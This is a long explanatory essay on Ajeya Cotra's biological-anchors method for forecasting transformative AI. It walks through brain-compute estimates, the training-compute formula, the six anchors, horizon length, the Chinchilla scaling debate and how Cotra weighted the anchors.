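# Weighting compute anchors in forecasts of human-level AI

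## What a compute anchor is and how it becomes a forecast

A compute anchor is a quantity, usually from biology, that a forecaster uses as a starting point for estimating how much computation it would take to train an AI system about as capable as a person. One example is the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Forecasters use anchors because no such AI system exists yet, so they can't look up how much computation its training required. If they can estimate that amount, and how quickly the computation available to AI developers is growing, they can estimate when a developer will have enough to train such a system.

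*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) was the fullest attempt of this kind. Ajeya Cotra was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI and wanted to know whether such AI had a serious chance of arriving within ten or twenty years. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary (2022), her calculation gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. She rounded her median to 2050.

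Forecasts based on biological anchors estimate how much computation human-level AI would need, and computation has a unit. A more natural method would be to list what AI could do fifty years ago, twenty years ago and today, and to extend the line. When Filan suggested this to Cotra in a 2021 interview, she objected that people cannot agree on what to plot. One person counts the jobs that AI has automated, gets 0.1 percent, and concludes that human-level AI is a thousand years off. Another notes that machines can already see, hear, move and use language, and concludes that it is a couple of years off. Filan then asked whether using a unit brings false precision. Cotra replied that her own uncertainty ran from roughly 10 to 80 years, and that a spread from one year to a thousand would be too wide. That seems fair, but the harder task is to argue that what happens in a nervous system is relevant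 to how much computation a company must buy.

### Units

Forecasters count computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a multiplication. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, while the computation a whole job requires is measured in total FLOP. These totals are very large, so they are written in scientific notation, where 1e28 means 10 to the power 28. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e28 and 1e31 are three orders of magnitude apart.

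A modern AI system acquires its abilities through training. A computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its answers. Training compute is the total FLOP used in this process, not counting the FLOP used to run the finished model. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

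Cotra thinks earlier brain-based forecasts went wrong by leaving out the computation needed for training. In the 1990s Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others estimated the brain's computing power and used falling hardware prices to project when a machine that powerful would cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. They expected human-level AI at that point, on dates between 2010 and 2030. But such a machine is of little use without the right program, and finding that program by training takes far more computation than running it. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 1e15 FLOP per second, and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, can perform about 1e17. At that speed, Fugaku would need about three million years to perform 1e31 FLOP, the typical training requirement under one of Cotra's lower anchors.

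Cotra's target is transformative AI, which she defines as AI that makes economic growth about ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five. This definition doesn't depend on whether a machine has feelings, or on whether one program or many do the work. So that she could estimate what training would require, Cotra narrowed the target to a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran copies of it everywhere. She thought that a "virtual human", able to do remote work about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person, would be sufficient, and that a somewhat less capable model might be. Transformative AI can therefore stand in for human-level AI, though it might require somewhat more or less capability.

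Nobody knows exactly how much compute it would take to train such a model, so the forecast starts from a probability distribution over possible amounts. Suppose a forecaster thinks the requirement lies somewhere between 1e28 and 1e34 FLOP but has no view about where. Spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale gives each factor of ten the same share, one sixth, and puts the median, the point with half the probability on either side, at 1e31. Spreading it evenly on an ordinary scale would put 90 percent of it above 1e33, because most of the numbers in the range are there. Cotra uses the logarithmic scale throughout. When she gives a median of 1e31, she considers requirements a hundred times larger or smaller quite possible.

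### From a quantity of compute to a year

A forecaster first estimates a distribution over the training compute that transformative AI requires, then projects how much compute the best-funded developer will be able to afford in each future year, and finds the year in which the affordable compute reaches the requirement.

Cotra estimated how much compute a developer would need to train transformative AI with the model designs and training methods of 2020, plus a few years of effort to set up the run. She fixed a date because better algorithms get the same result from less compute. OpenAI researchers had found that the compute needed to reach a given standard in image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every sixteen months. Cotra assumed slower progress towards transformative AI, with a halving every two to three and a half years, reasoning that researchers improve fastest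 on narrow tasks with a clear measure of success. A FLOP used in 2040 should therefore achieve more than a FLOP used in 2020. To compare them, a forecaster can convert a later training run into 2020-equivalent compute, the amount that 2020 algorithms would have needed for the same result.

Affordability then depends on three trends: how much developers will spend on one training run, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how far algorithms have improved. For any year Y,

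P(Y) = probability that C ≤ S(Y) × E(Y) × A(Y)

where C is the uncertain requirement with 2020 algorithms, S is the largest sum anyone will spend on a run, E is FLOP per dollar, and A is the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020. The right-hand side is the 2020-equivalent compute within reach that year. P(Y) is the share of the distribution that lies at or below it.

Cotra's main assumptions were roughly these. A dollar bought 1e17 FLOP in 2020, and the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. The most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would double about every two years until it approached 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. Carried forward to 2040, these trends give a run of about $180 billion at 2.6e19 FLOP per dollar, or 5e30 FLOP. If algorithms halve the requirement every three years, they will have cut it a hundredfold by then,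 so the run is worth about 5e32 FLOP in 2020 terms. A requirement of 1e31 would be comfortably affordable in 2040, and one of 3e34 would still be some sixty times too expensive. (Cotra's own model is more elaborate, with different rates of algorithmic progress for different anchors and ceilings on how far the trends can run.)

The recipe treats compute as the scarce input. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, defended this on the grounds that many successful methods existed for decades before researchers had the compute to make them work, and that compute had grown far more than algorithmic efficiency. But developers also need data, researchers, experiments and a way to give a model a huge number of tries at the task that matters. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, acknowledged that this could make the forecast too early, but still thought it was on balance more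 likely to be too late, since ingenuity might find a method that needs much less compute than brute force. One reader of *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra released her work, argued that someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can still use the framework by moving probability towards very high requirements and letting them fall at whatever rate data collection improves. That works arithmetically, but C then no longer measures compute alone, and the biological comparisons are less informative about it.

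Changing only the assumptions about affordability can move the forecast date a long way. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, kept Cotra's distribution over compute requirements but replaced her trends with those of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, from a 2022 tournament. The median date moved from around 2050 to around 2090. Most of the gap came from compute prices, which the superforecasters expected to halve every 4.1 years, and above all from spending, which they expected to double only every 8.4 years. They also predicted that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, but developers had already spent more than that by 2023. We can quickly check forecasts of prices and spending against events, but nobody can check the compute requirement that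 way until somebody builds the system, which is why so much of the argument depends on the choice of anchor.

### The six anchors

Cotra used six anchors. For two of them, lifetime and evolution, she estimated the total FLOP used in the biological process and treated it as a guide to training compute. For the other four, she started from the brain's FLOP per second, assumed a model that uses about ten times as many, and extrapolated from existing neural networks how much training it would need.

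Those four also depend on the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in human-speed time, a model needs before one attempt can be judged and learned from. A language model guessing the next word finds out at once whether it was right. A model playing StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game. Under natural selection, the result comes only after an animal has lived for years and has either reproduced or failed to. Each lesson takes more computation when the horizon is longer.

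| Anchor | The idea | Median training compute, 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32, with an allowance for cruder algorithms | ~1e28 FLOP |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network learns from attempts lasting seconds to minutes | ~1e31 FLOP |
| Genome | A model with the brain's speed has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and learns from attempts lasting years | ~3e33 FLOP |
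| Neural network, medium horizon | A roughly brain-sized network learns from attempts lasting hours to days | ~3e34 FLOP |
| Neural network, long horizon | A roughly brain-sized network learns from attempts lasting months to years | ~1e38 FLOP |
| Evolution | Training takes about as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | ~1e41 FLOP |

The top and bottom rows differ by thirteen orders of magnitude. Under the simple trends above, with spending capped at 1 percent of GDP, the lifetime median becomes affordable around 2028. The evolution median doesn't become affordable until the mid-2070s, even if hardware and algorithms improve without limit. So two forecasters who agree about every price and budget would place their even-odds dates more than forty years apart if one were sure of the lifetime anchor and the other of the evolution anchor. An error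 of one order of magnitude in any single median moves that anchor's date by only three or four years.

Few people are sure which anchor is right, so Cotra weighted each one by the probability that the smallest sufficient amount of training compute lies where that anchor predicts. She used the smallest amount because once a method works, nobody needs one that uses more compute. Her overall distribution is a mixture, or weighted average, of the six anchors' distributions. She reserved a tenth of the probability for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, and assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century. She told Filan that the overall distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

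She also told him that assigning the weights was "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise", and that almost all the criticism she had received was about them. Her critics thought either that the lifetime anchor's compute would be enough or that nothing much smaller than the evolution anchor's would be. They seldom wanted small adjustments to an anchor. Such disagreements depend on at least three cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's weights.

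The weight each anchor deserves depends partly on how easily intelligence improves near human level. If a slightly larger brain, or slightly more compute or design effort, adds a lot of ability, then evolution may have needed only a short final step to reach human minds, and a developer with a nearly adequate model may be close to human-level AI. If each gain takes a much larger increase, the anchors that require more compute look more plausible.

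Another concerns the design of the brain. If the brain is mostly one general learning method, which can produce a mathematician or a hunter depending on what it learns from, then someone who finds that method might need only about a lifetime of experience to train an AI. If it is a collection of specialised parts that natural selection tuned for separate jobs, training may have to redo much of that tuning.

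The remaining question is what the size of the genome implies. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes, while the brain has between about 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, the connections between its neurons, so the genome cannot list them one by one. Whatever evolution built into a newborn had to fit in those 750 megabytes, along with the instructions for the rest of the body. This may mean that evolution supplied little that training would have to reproduce, but even a small genome could take an enormous search to find.

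## How each anchor is calculated

Five of the six anchors depend on an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs each second. The exception is the evolution anchor, where most of the computation comes from animals about as simple as a worm.

### The brain's computation

Cotra took her estimate from Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He consulted more than thirty experts and used four methods.

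Carlsmith relied most on estimating the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance. Each of the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses carries a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second, which makes roughly 1e13 to 2e15 signals a second. If a computer can reproduce the effect of each signal with one FLOP, it needs about 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP per second. If each signal takes a hundred FLOP, the top of the range rises to about 1e17. He found the whole range from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second plausible.

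Carlsmith's other methods gave weaker evidence. One scales up from the compute that artificial systems need to approximate the retina, but the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain. Another uses the brain's energy supply to set a ceiling, because physics requires a minimum amount of energy to erase a bit of information. Carlsmith also mentioned estimates based on the rate at which information moves around the brain, though he had not checked them. He concluded that 1e15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, and put the chance that more than 1e21 is needed below 10 percent. These methods can only show that a given budget is enough. A smaller one might also be enough, since the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way.

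Later estimates differ mostly in what they count. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) keeps Carlsmith's 1e15, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 1e16, the middle of a range from 1e15 to 1e17. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives much higher figures, from about 9e16 to 6e18. But the lower of its two calculations assumes that neurons fire as fast as they physically can, a thousand or more times a second. Real synapses carry about one signal a second, so the calculation estimates the brain's peak capacity, and I would be wary of treating it as a rival central estimate.

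FLOP per second may also be the wrong constraint to focus on. Carlsmith assumed that the computer had all the memory and communication bandwidth it needed. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed attempts to simulate brains and found that memory and the speed of connections between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than raw processing does. Copying a brain's internal dynamics, as those simulations try to do, is harder than matching its performance, but a forecast that counts only FLOP leaves out memory and bandwidth limits.

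Cotra centred her estimate for a transformative model on 1e16 FLOP per second, ten times her estimate for the human brain, because she thought the network designs of 2020 were somewhat cruder than what evolution had found. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, had briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run. Cotra's tenfold penalty is at the low end of that range.

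### The formula for the neural network anchors

For the three neural network anchors, Cotra used a formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the model performs per second of human-speed experience, and H is the effective horizon length in seconds, so F × H is the compute used in one attempt. K × P^α is the number of attempts that training takes. P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants estimated from how data requirements grew with model size in existing systems. In a worked example, Cotra set K to 1,700 and α to 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many attempts.

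Cotra derived P, the number of parameters, from F. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input, and Cotra thought a transformative model would need to do this 0.1 to 10 times a second, which is about how often a synapse carries a signal. This rate also fits human speeds, since people speak about 2.5 words a second, read about four, and react in a quarter of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra settled on about 30, a little above the middle on a log scale, because developers would prefer a model with fewer parameters that needed less data. Dividing an F of 1e16 by 30 gives about 3e14 parameters, which is close to the number of synapses in a brain.

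For the short-horizon anchor, Cotra's distribution for H is uniform on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000 seconds, with a median of 32 seconds.

- Number of attempts: 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e14, or about two per parameter.
- Cost of one attempt: 1e16 FLOP per second × 32 seconds ≈ 3e17 FLOP.
- Training compute: 6.5e14 × 3e17 ≈ 2e32 FLOP.

Cotra's reported median for this anchor is about 1e31, roughly twenty times lower than this calculation gives. Its results for the other two horizons are also too high, but by less.

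| Anchor | Range of H | Median H | Product of central values | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2e32 | ~1e31 |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 2e35 | ~3e34 |
| Long horizon | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 2e38 | ~1e38 |

Cotra does not explain the difference where she reports the medians. She combined whole probability distributions, and if some were lopsided, the median of the result could lie below the product of the central values. A smaller K may also contribute. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her estimate for a model with 1e15 parameters as H × 1e30 FLOP, whereas K = 1,700 would make it H × 1.7e31. But changing K would shift all three medians by the same factor, so it cannot alone explain gaps of about twentyfold, sevenfold and twofold. A twentyfold error would move the short-horizon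 anchor's date by four or five years, which is small beside the other uncertainties. I keep her reported medians because her forecast was built on them.

The formula also makes training compute very sensitive to the brain estimate. Because Cotra derived P from F, a tenfold higher estimate of the brain's computing power means ten times the compute per second of experience and about six times as many attempts, so training compute rises about sixtyfold. Replacing Carlsmith's 1e15 with 1e16 would therefore raise all three neural network medians by nearly two orders of magnitude, and using the 6e18 figure would raise them by almost seven.

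### How long is the horizon?

H was the input Cotra was least sure of. She thought any value from one second to several years was plausible, and because training compute is proportional to H, this range alone makes the compute estimate vary by about eight orders of magnitude.

Cotra expected models with short horizons to do a lot of useful work. For example, a company could automate customer service calls by training a model on general text, then on call transcripts, and then adjusting it based on people's ratings of its answers. The horizon would be at most the few minutes a call lasts, and probably much less, because most of the training would go into producing sensible English, where the model can learn from every word. Cotra guessed that this kind of training could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 percent of the work people are paid for.

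The case for long horizons rests on Cotra's view that a single model could transform the economy only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as a person, whether it was replacing workers or doing research in a field where human researchers couldn't keep up. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the parameters after each batch of examples and is far less efficient than that. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, trained on 400,000 years of play at human speed, and OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2, trained on 7,000 years, while a professional player needs a few years.

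Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more efficient with data, so Cotra doubted that anyone would soon write a learning algorithm by hand that matched people. She expected developers to use meta-learning instead, in which gradient descent finds a model with its own, better way of learning. If a skill takes a person months to acquire, a developer may have to watch a model through months of experience before seeing whether it learns better than another. Natural selection had the same problem. Cotra supposed that it had improved animals' ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years, and she took the length of a generation as her default horizon, meaning the time each attempt takes. She did not infer from this that training would need as much computation as evolution did.

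One of Cotra's examples shows why meta-learning might have looked unpromising in 2020 even if it worked. Suppose a developer wants a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person, so that each attempt takes an hour. Cotra assumed a model about a tenth the size of a mouse's brain, with 3e9 parameters, running at 1e11 FLOP per second. The formula gives 3,600 × 1e11 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8, or about 2e25 FLOP. That would have cost $200 million at 2020 prices, and nobody would pay so much for a model that learns video games.

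Cotra listed several ways in which developers might avoid the long horizon:

- People can judge actions before the results are in. Parents praise a child for brushing her teeth and do not wait to see whether she gets cavities, and a developer can reward a model in the same way or train it to imitate human experts.
- A long decision may break down into short steps of reasoning. If a model can learn each step, it can run many of them in sequence, and the developer can then train it to reach the same answer directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, learned from its own searches in much this way.
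- Skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. A model that has properly learned to add four-digit numbers may be able to add forty-digit ones.
- The long-horizon part of a task may be simple. OpenAI Five beat strong human teams while looking only about two minutes ahead, because it was so good at close combat that its mediocre overall strategy was sufficient.
- Some valuable work has a naturally shorter horizon, such as deciding whether to invest in a company or advising a new client on a legal problem.

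She thought it would take years of practice to make full use of these, so short horizons were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020.

Real training would mix horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra considered a model that spends a fraction q of its training on one-second skills, the same fraction of what remains on ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, so training takes about 150,000 times as much compute in the second case. Nobody had a good way of measuring q. Cotra at first thought it more likely that long-horizon skills would account for most of the compute, but ended up very unsure. She reported that differing intuitions about this were an important source of disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to.

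Experiments since then support part of the formula. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards, to train models on several video games and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. The best model size grew with compute as a power law, much as it does for language models. But a model learning Dota 2 needed about 2,000 times as much training as a model of the same size learning the digits. So a multiplier that depends on the task seems to exist, and to vary by orders of magnitude.

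The toy task also let the horizon, the number of steps ahead the algorithm looked for rewards, vary from 1 to 256. The number of tries needed to reach 99 percent accuracy was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. The formula has only the proportional part. If the fixed part is large for real tasks, a horizon a thousand times longer needs less than a thousand times as much compute, and the long-horizon anchor is too high. But every step of the toy task gave a reward, so the model never had to explore to find one. Cotra's effective horizon is also meant to cover rare and noisy rewards, which could raise the compute needed.

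Other work casts doubt on using the formula for long tasks. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) shows that a model's average score in a game does not extrapolate well as compute grows, though a rating based on the Elo system used in chess does. It also argues against scaling laws for arbitrary environments. In Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a researcher accepted that the number of attempts probably grows in proportion to parameters, but doubted that anyone could measure a task's horizon well enough to forecast with it. Running a company has a feedback loop of months or years, yet a person learning to run one gets much of the useful feedback sooner. A developer can also train a model mostly on short tasks and use only a little long-horizon data at the end. The researcher suggested leaning towards shorter horizons, since developers had so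 often managed to turn long problems into short ones. That seems right to me, but it is only a reason to give the longest of the three horizons less probability and does not show that it is wrong.

### The Chinchilla dispute

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), published two years after Cotra's report, gave new evidence on α, the exponent that sets how fast data requirements grow with model size. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 language models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more tokens, the words and word fragments it trains on. Earlier work at OpenAI had implied that with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and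 the number of tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments' use of the same training schedule for every run, which underestimated how much models could learn in shorter runs.

DeepMind tested the result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 60 percent for Gopher. This work led to the rule of thumb of twenty training tokens per parameter.

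Hoffmann and colleagues recommend about twenty tokens per parameter, which makes α 1 instead of 0.8 in Cotra's formula. For a model the size of GPT-3, they recommend 3.7 trillion tokens, while her constants give about 1.7 trillion attempts. If each token counts as one attempt, the two differ only by a factor of two. At 3e14 parameters, the difference is ninefold, with 6e15 tokens against her 6.5e14 attempts.

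Training a language model takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so this model would take 6 × 3e14 × 6e15, or about 1e31 FLOP. This happens to equal Cotra's short-horizon median, but the calculation is simpler and uses a horizon of one token. It also extends the trend four orders of magnitude beyond the largest model in the experiments.

nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked what this finding implied for Cotra's forecast, and the replies disagreed about whether it made human-level AI look closer or further away. Jacob Hilton, who worked on the reinforcement learning experiments above, pointed out that if a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current ones, changing the exponent from 0.8 to 1 multiplies its training compute by ten. That would delay the forecast by a few years, to the extent that one trusts the neural network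 anchors. Daniel Kokotajlo thought the finding should shorten timelines, because developers had been training inefficiently and could now reach any given level of performance with less compute. This meant that a transformative model would need fewer parameters than Cotra had supposed.

nostalgebraist thought that the discovery brought real human-level AI closer while pushing Cotra's date back. Her model has a fixed size, because she derived it from the brain's computation. If someone finds a better way to train, a brain-sized model becomes more capable, but her forecast still waits until a developer can afford a model of that size.

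I think both sides are right about different quantities. Hilton is right about how much compute it takes to train a brain-sized model properly. But the forecast depends on the smallest amount of compute that produces transformative AI, and if training improves, a model smaller than the brain might be enough. So whether Chinchilla raises the estimate depends on whether the brain comparison shows how large the model must be, or only how much ability a given amount of computation can support. Cotra could count the improvement in training as algorithmic progress. Hilton replied that it was not worth several years of progress beyond what he would have expected anyway, so he thought this effect was much smaller than the tenfold increase. nostalgebraist added that Cotra had already given considerable probability to exponents of 1 and above, so the whole correction is smaller than it first looks.

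Later work has mostly upheld the finding for language models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the compute budget because the benefits of size and of data fall off at nearly the same rate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other groups had replicated the equal growth, though one found that fewer tokens per parameter were best with higher-quality data. Developers often ignore the ratio on purpose. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), some train small models on far more data than the ratio recommends because small models are cheaper to run, so current models are poor evidence about the minimum compute needed for a given ability.

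Parameter count may also be the wrong measure of a network's size. Some networks use only a fraction of their parameters on each input, and others use the same parameter many times. Hilton and colleagues suggested comparing such networks by the FLOP they perform on each input, which is closer to the quantity Cotra took from the brain.

### The genome anchor

The genome anchor uses the same formula with a far smaller P. Cotra supposed that a model could manage with 7.5e8 parameters, one for each byte of human DNA, while still performing 1e16 FLOP per second. On this view, evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, rather than among all possible brains, and human designers might do something similar. Since natural selection took generations to improve the abilities in question, she set H between 1 and 32 years, with a middle value of about 5 years.

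Reducing P from 3e14 to 7.5e8 cuts the number of attempts about 30,000-fold, to 1,700 × (7.5e8)^0.8, or roughly 2e10. Five years is 1.6e8 seconds, so the central values multiply to 1e16 × 1.6e8 × 2e10, about 3e34 FLOP. Cotra's median is again lower than the product, by a factor of ten, at about 3e33.

Each parameter would have to take part in more than ten million FLOP a second, when Cotra's range for ordinary networks runs from 0.1 to 1,000. She doubted that researchers could design such a model within a few years. She found it more sensible to train an ordinary large network and treat the genome's size as a guess at how many long-horizon lessons it needs, with everything else learned over short horizons. (Whether the genome can bear that reading is a separate argument.)

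### The lifetime anchor

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumed that training algorithms are about as efficient as human learning and that a capable person takes 1e9 seconds, about 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At 1e15 FLOP per second, a brain performs 1e24 FLOP in that time. That amount is about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, and would have cost about $10 million in 2020.

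Cotra did not believe that 1e24 FLOP would be enough, and moved the median up by three orders of magnitude. She gave four reasons.

- Existing models already needed far more experience than a lifetime without being transformative. GPT-3 had read for the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes, OpenAI Five had played for 200 and AlphaStar for 10,000.
- She had assumed that a model needs ten times the brain's FLOP per second, and a larger model also needs more data, so the penalty on training should be nearer a hundredfold.
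- Training a model resembles manufacturing something more than running it. In Christiano's comparison, human products cost about 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts, a larger gap than for energy use.
- Babies may be born with a head start, such as a readiness to recognise faces, learn language or expect objects to have edges. Researchers would have to discover how to build these in, or else train the model for longer so that it could catch up.

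Cotra called the choice of three orders of magnitude somewhat arbitrary. She gave the distribution a long tail towards higher values, which resulted in a median of 1e27 FLOP. She then reduced the probability on amounts that companies could already afford, because someone would probably have trained a transformative model already if those amounts were enough. She ruled out amounts below 1e23 FLOP, did not discount those above 1e27, and applied a discount in between that shrank as the amount grew. This moved the median to 1e28 FLOP, which she used in the forecast.

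The lifetime anchor is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives about 6e30 FLOP for a model running at 1e16 FLOP per second with 3e14 parameters, even with a horizon of one second. That is several hundred times the lifetime median. Cotra saw two ways the anchor could still be right. A much smaller model might be enough, perhaps one running at 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per second and learning from attempts that last 1 to 10 seconds, for which the formula gives between 1e23 and 7e25 FLOP. Or researchers might find a way to train a brain-sized model on far less data than any previous trend suggests. She thought both unlikely. Someone who expects the second to happen soon will find the lifetime anchor much more plausible than she did.

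### The evolution anchor

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that human researchers can search for intelligence about as efficiently as natural selection did, starting from something as simple as a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells. Her estimate depends on how long nervous systems have existed and how much computation they were performing at any one time.

Cotra calculated the evolution anchor by multiplying the time since animals with neurons appeared by an estimate of how much computation animals perform per second. Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 1e16 seconds. To estimate the computation, she started with nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Perhaps 1e21 of them are alive at any moment, and the best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so she assumed each worm performs 10,000 FLOP per second. Together they perform about 1e25 FLOP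 per second. Seven billion people at 1e15 each perform about 7e24, almost as much, but there have been billions of people only very recently, whereas the number of very small animals has probably changed little. Cotra therefore used the nematode figure for the whole period, which gives 1e41 FLOP.

An error in the estimate for the human brain barely changes the evolution anchor. The number of small animals and the FLOP per second of a worm matter much more, and Cotra said that she had not investigated either thoroughly. The anchor may be too low because she left out the computation needed to simulate DNA, which for an animal with very few neurons might exceed the computation needed to simulate its nervous system. However, researchers could probably do better than natural selection, for instance by using smaller populations or testing directly for the abilities they want, and this would make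 the anchor too high.

Cotra left the median at 1e41, treating these two considerations as roughly offsetting. She gave the distribution a long tail towards smaller amounts, since a search as efficient as evolution's might well succeed with less compute. Critics disagree about whether 1e41 is a safe upper limit, because evolution may have been lucky.

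## How the 2020 weights were set

The six anchors give different answers to the same question, so Cotra weighted each one by how much she believed it. Her weights are below.

| Anchor | Weight | Probability that this anchor's compute, or less, is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 65% |
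| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10% | 90% |
| None of them | 10% | |

### What a weight means

An anchor's weight concerns how much compute the smallest sufficient training run needs, whatever the training method. Cotra counted an anchor as right if any successful training run used an amount of compute squarely within its distribution, even if the run looked nothing like the one she described. Suppose a developer trains a model on simulated lives that last for years, as in the long-horizon anchor, but finds a trick that cuts the total compute to 1e31 FLOP. That run would count in favour of the short-horizon anchor.

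A forecaster who is certain that nobody will build a network as compact as the genome can't give the genome anchor zero weight on those grounds, because an ordinary network trained partly on long tasks might also need about 3e33 FLOP. Cotra's reasons for her weights, however, are mostly about methods. She lowered an anchor's weight when she doubted that the training it describes would work, but that doubt is a good guide to the weight only if no other method is likely to need the same amount of compute.

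The distributions also overlap. The genome and medium-horizon medians are a factor of ten apart and both distributions cover many orders of magnitude, so a requirement of 1e34 FLOP would fit either. Moving ten points of probability from one to the other hardly changes the forecast. Moving ten points from the evolution anchor to the lifetime anchor takes them from the 2070s to the late 2020s. (The weights then serve as shares in an average, a step that David Roodman, an economist who reviewed the forecast, criticised.)

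### Starting from the expensive end

Cotra began by asking whether the evolution anchor's compute, or less, would be enough. She thought people's intuitions would differ less about this than about how to divide the probability among the smaller anchors. The question is also easier because a developer with more compute can do everything that a developer with less can do, so a forecaster can judge whether 1e41 FLOP would be enough without knowing which method needing less compute might have worked.

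She put the probability at about 90 percent. Machine learning had already made good progress on abilities that natural selection strongly favoured, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with far less compute than evolution used. By her estimates, AlphaStar's whole training run used less compute than one second of evolution. If researchers were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were something like tiny jellyfish. This is good evidence that training is more efficient than evolution on a task with a clear score, but weaker evidence about learning new skills quickly, which 2020 models could not do well.

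She also argued from the size of the evolution anchor, which at 1e41 FLOP is almost twenty orders of magnitude more compute than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. That is enough to train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than the largest at the time, on far more data than existing trends suggest it would need. She doubted that even an expert could be confident that such a run would fail, since hardly any experts had considered one. A researcher can consistently accept that 1e41 FLOP would be enough for human-level AI and think that machine learning is nowhere near it.

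Cotra then gave about an 80 percent chance that the compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough to train a transformative model. She called this anchor a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side. It applies the neural network formula to attempts lasting months or years and assumes that developers find no shortcut. If even this much compute were too little, she thought there would probably be one of two reasons. Gradient descent might be unable to find a transformative model at any realistic scale, perhaps because it keeps getting stuck on mediocre solutions. Or her estimates might be too low, for instance because the brain does much more computation than she supposed.

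She saw no strong reason to be confident of either. Simple versions of gradient descent had already produced many useful abilities, including language. The missing ability was fast learning, and the models might have been too small for it. By her estimate, the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which did not seem obviously wrong to her.

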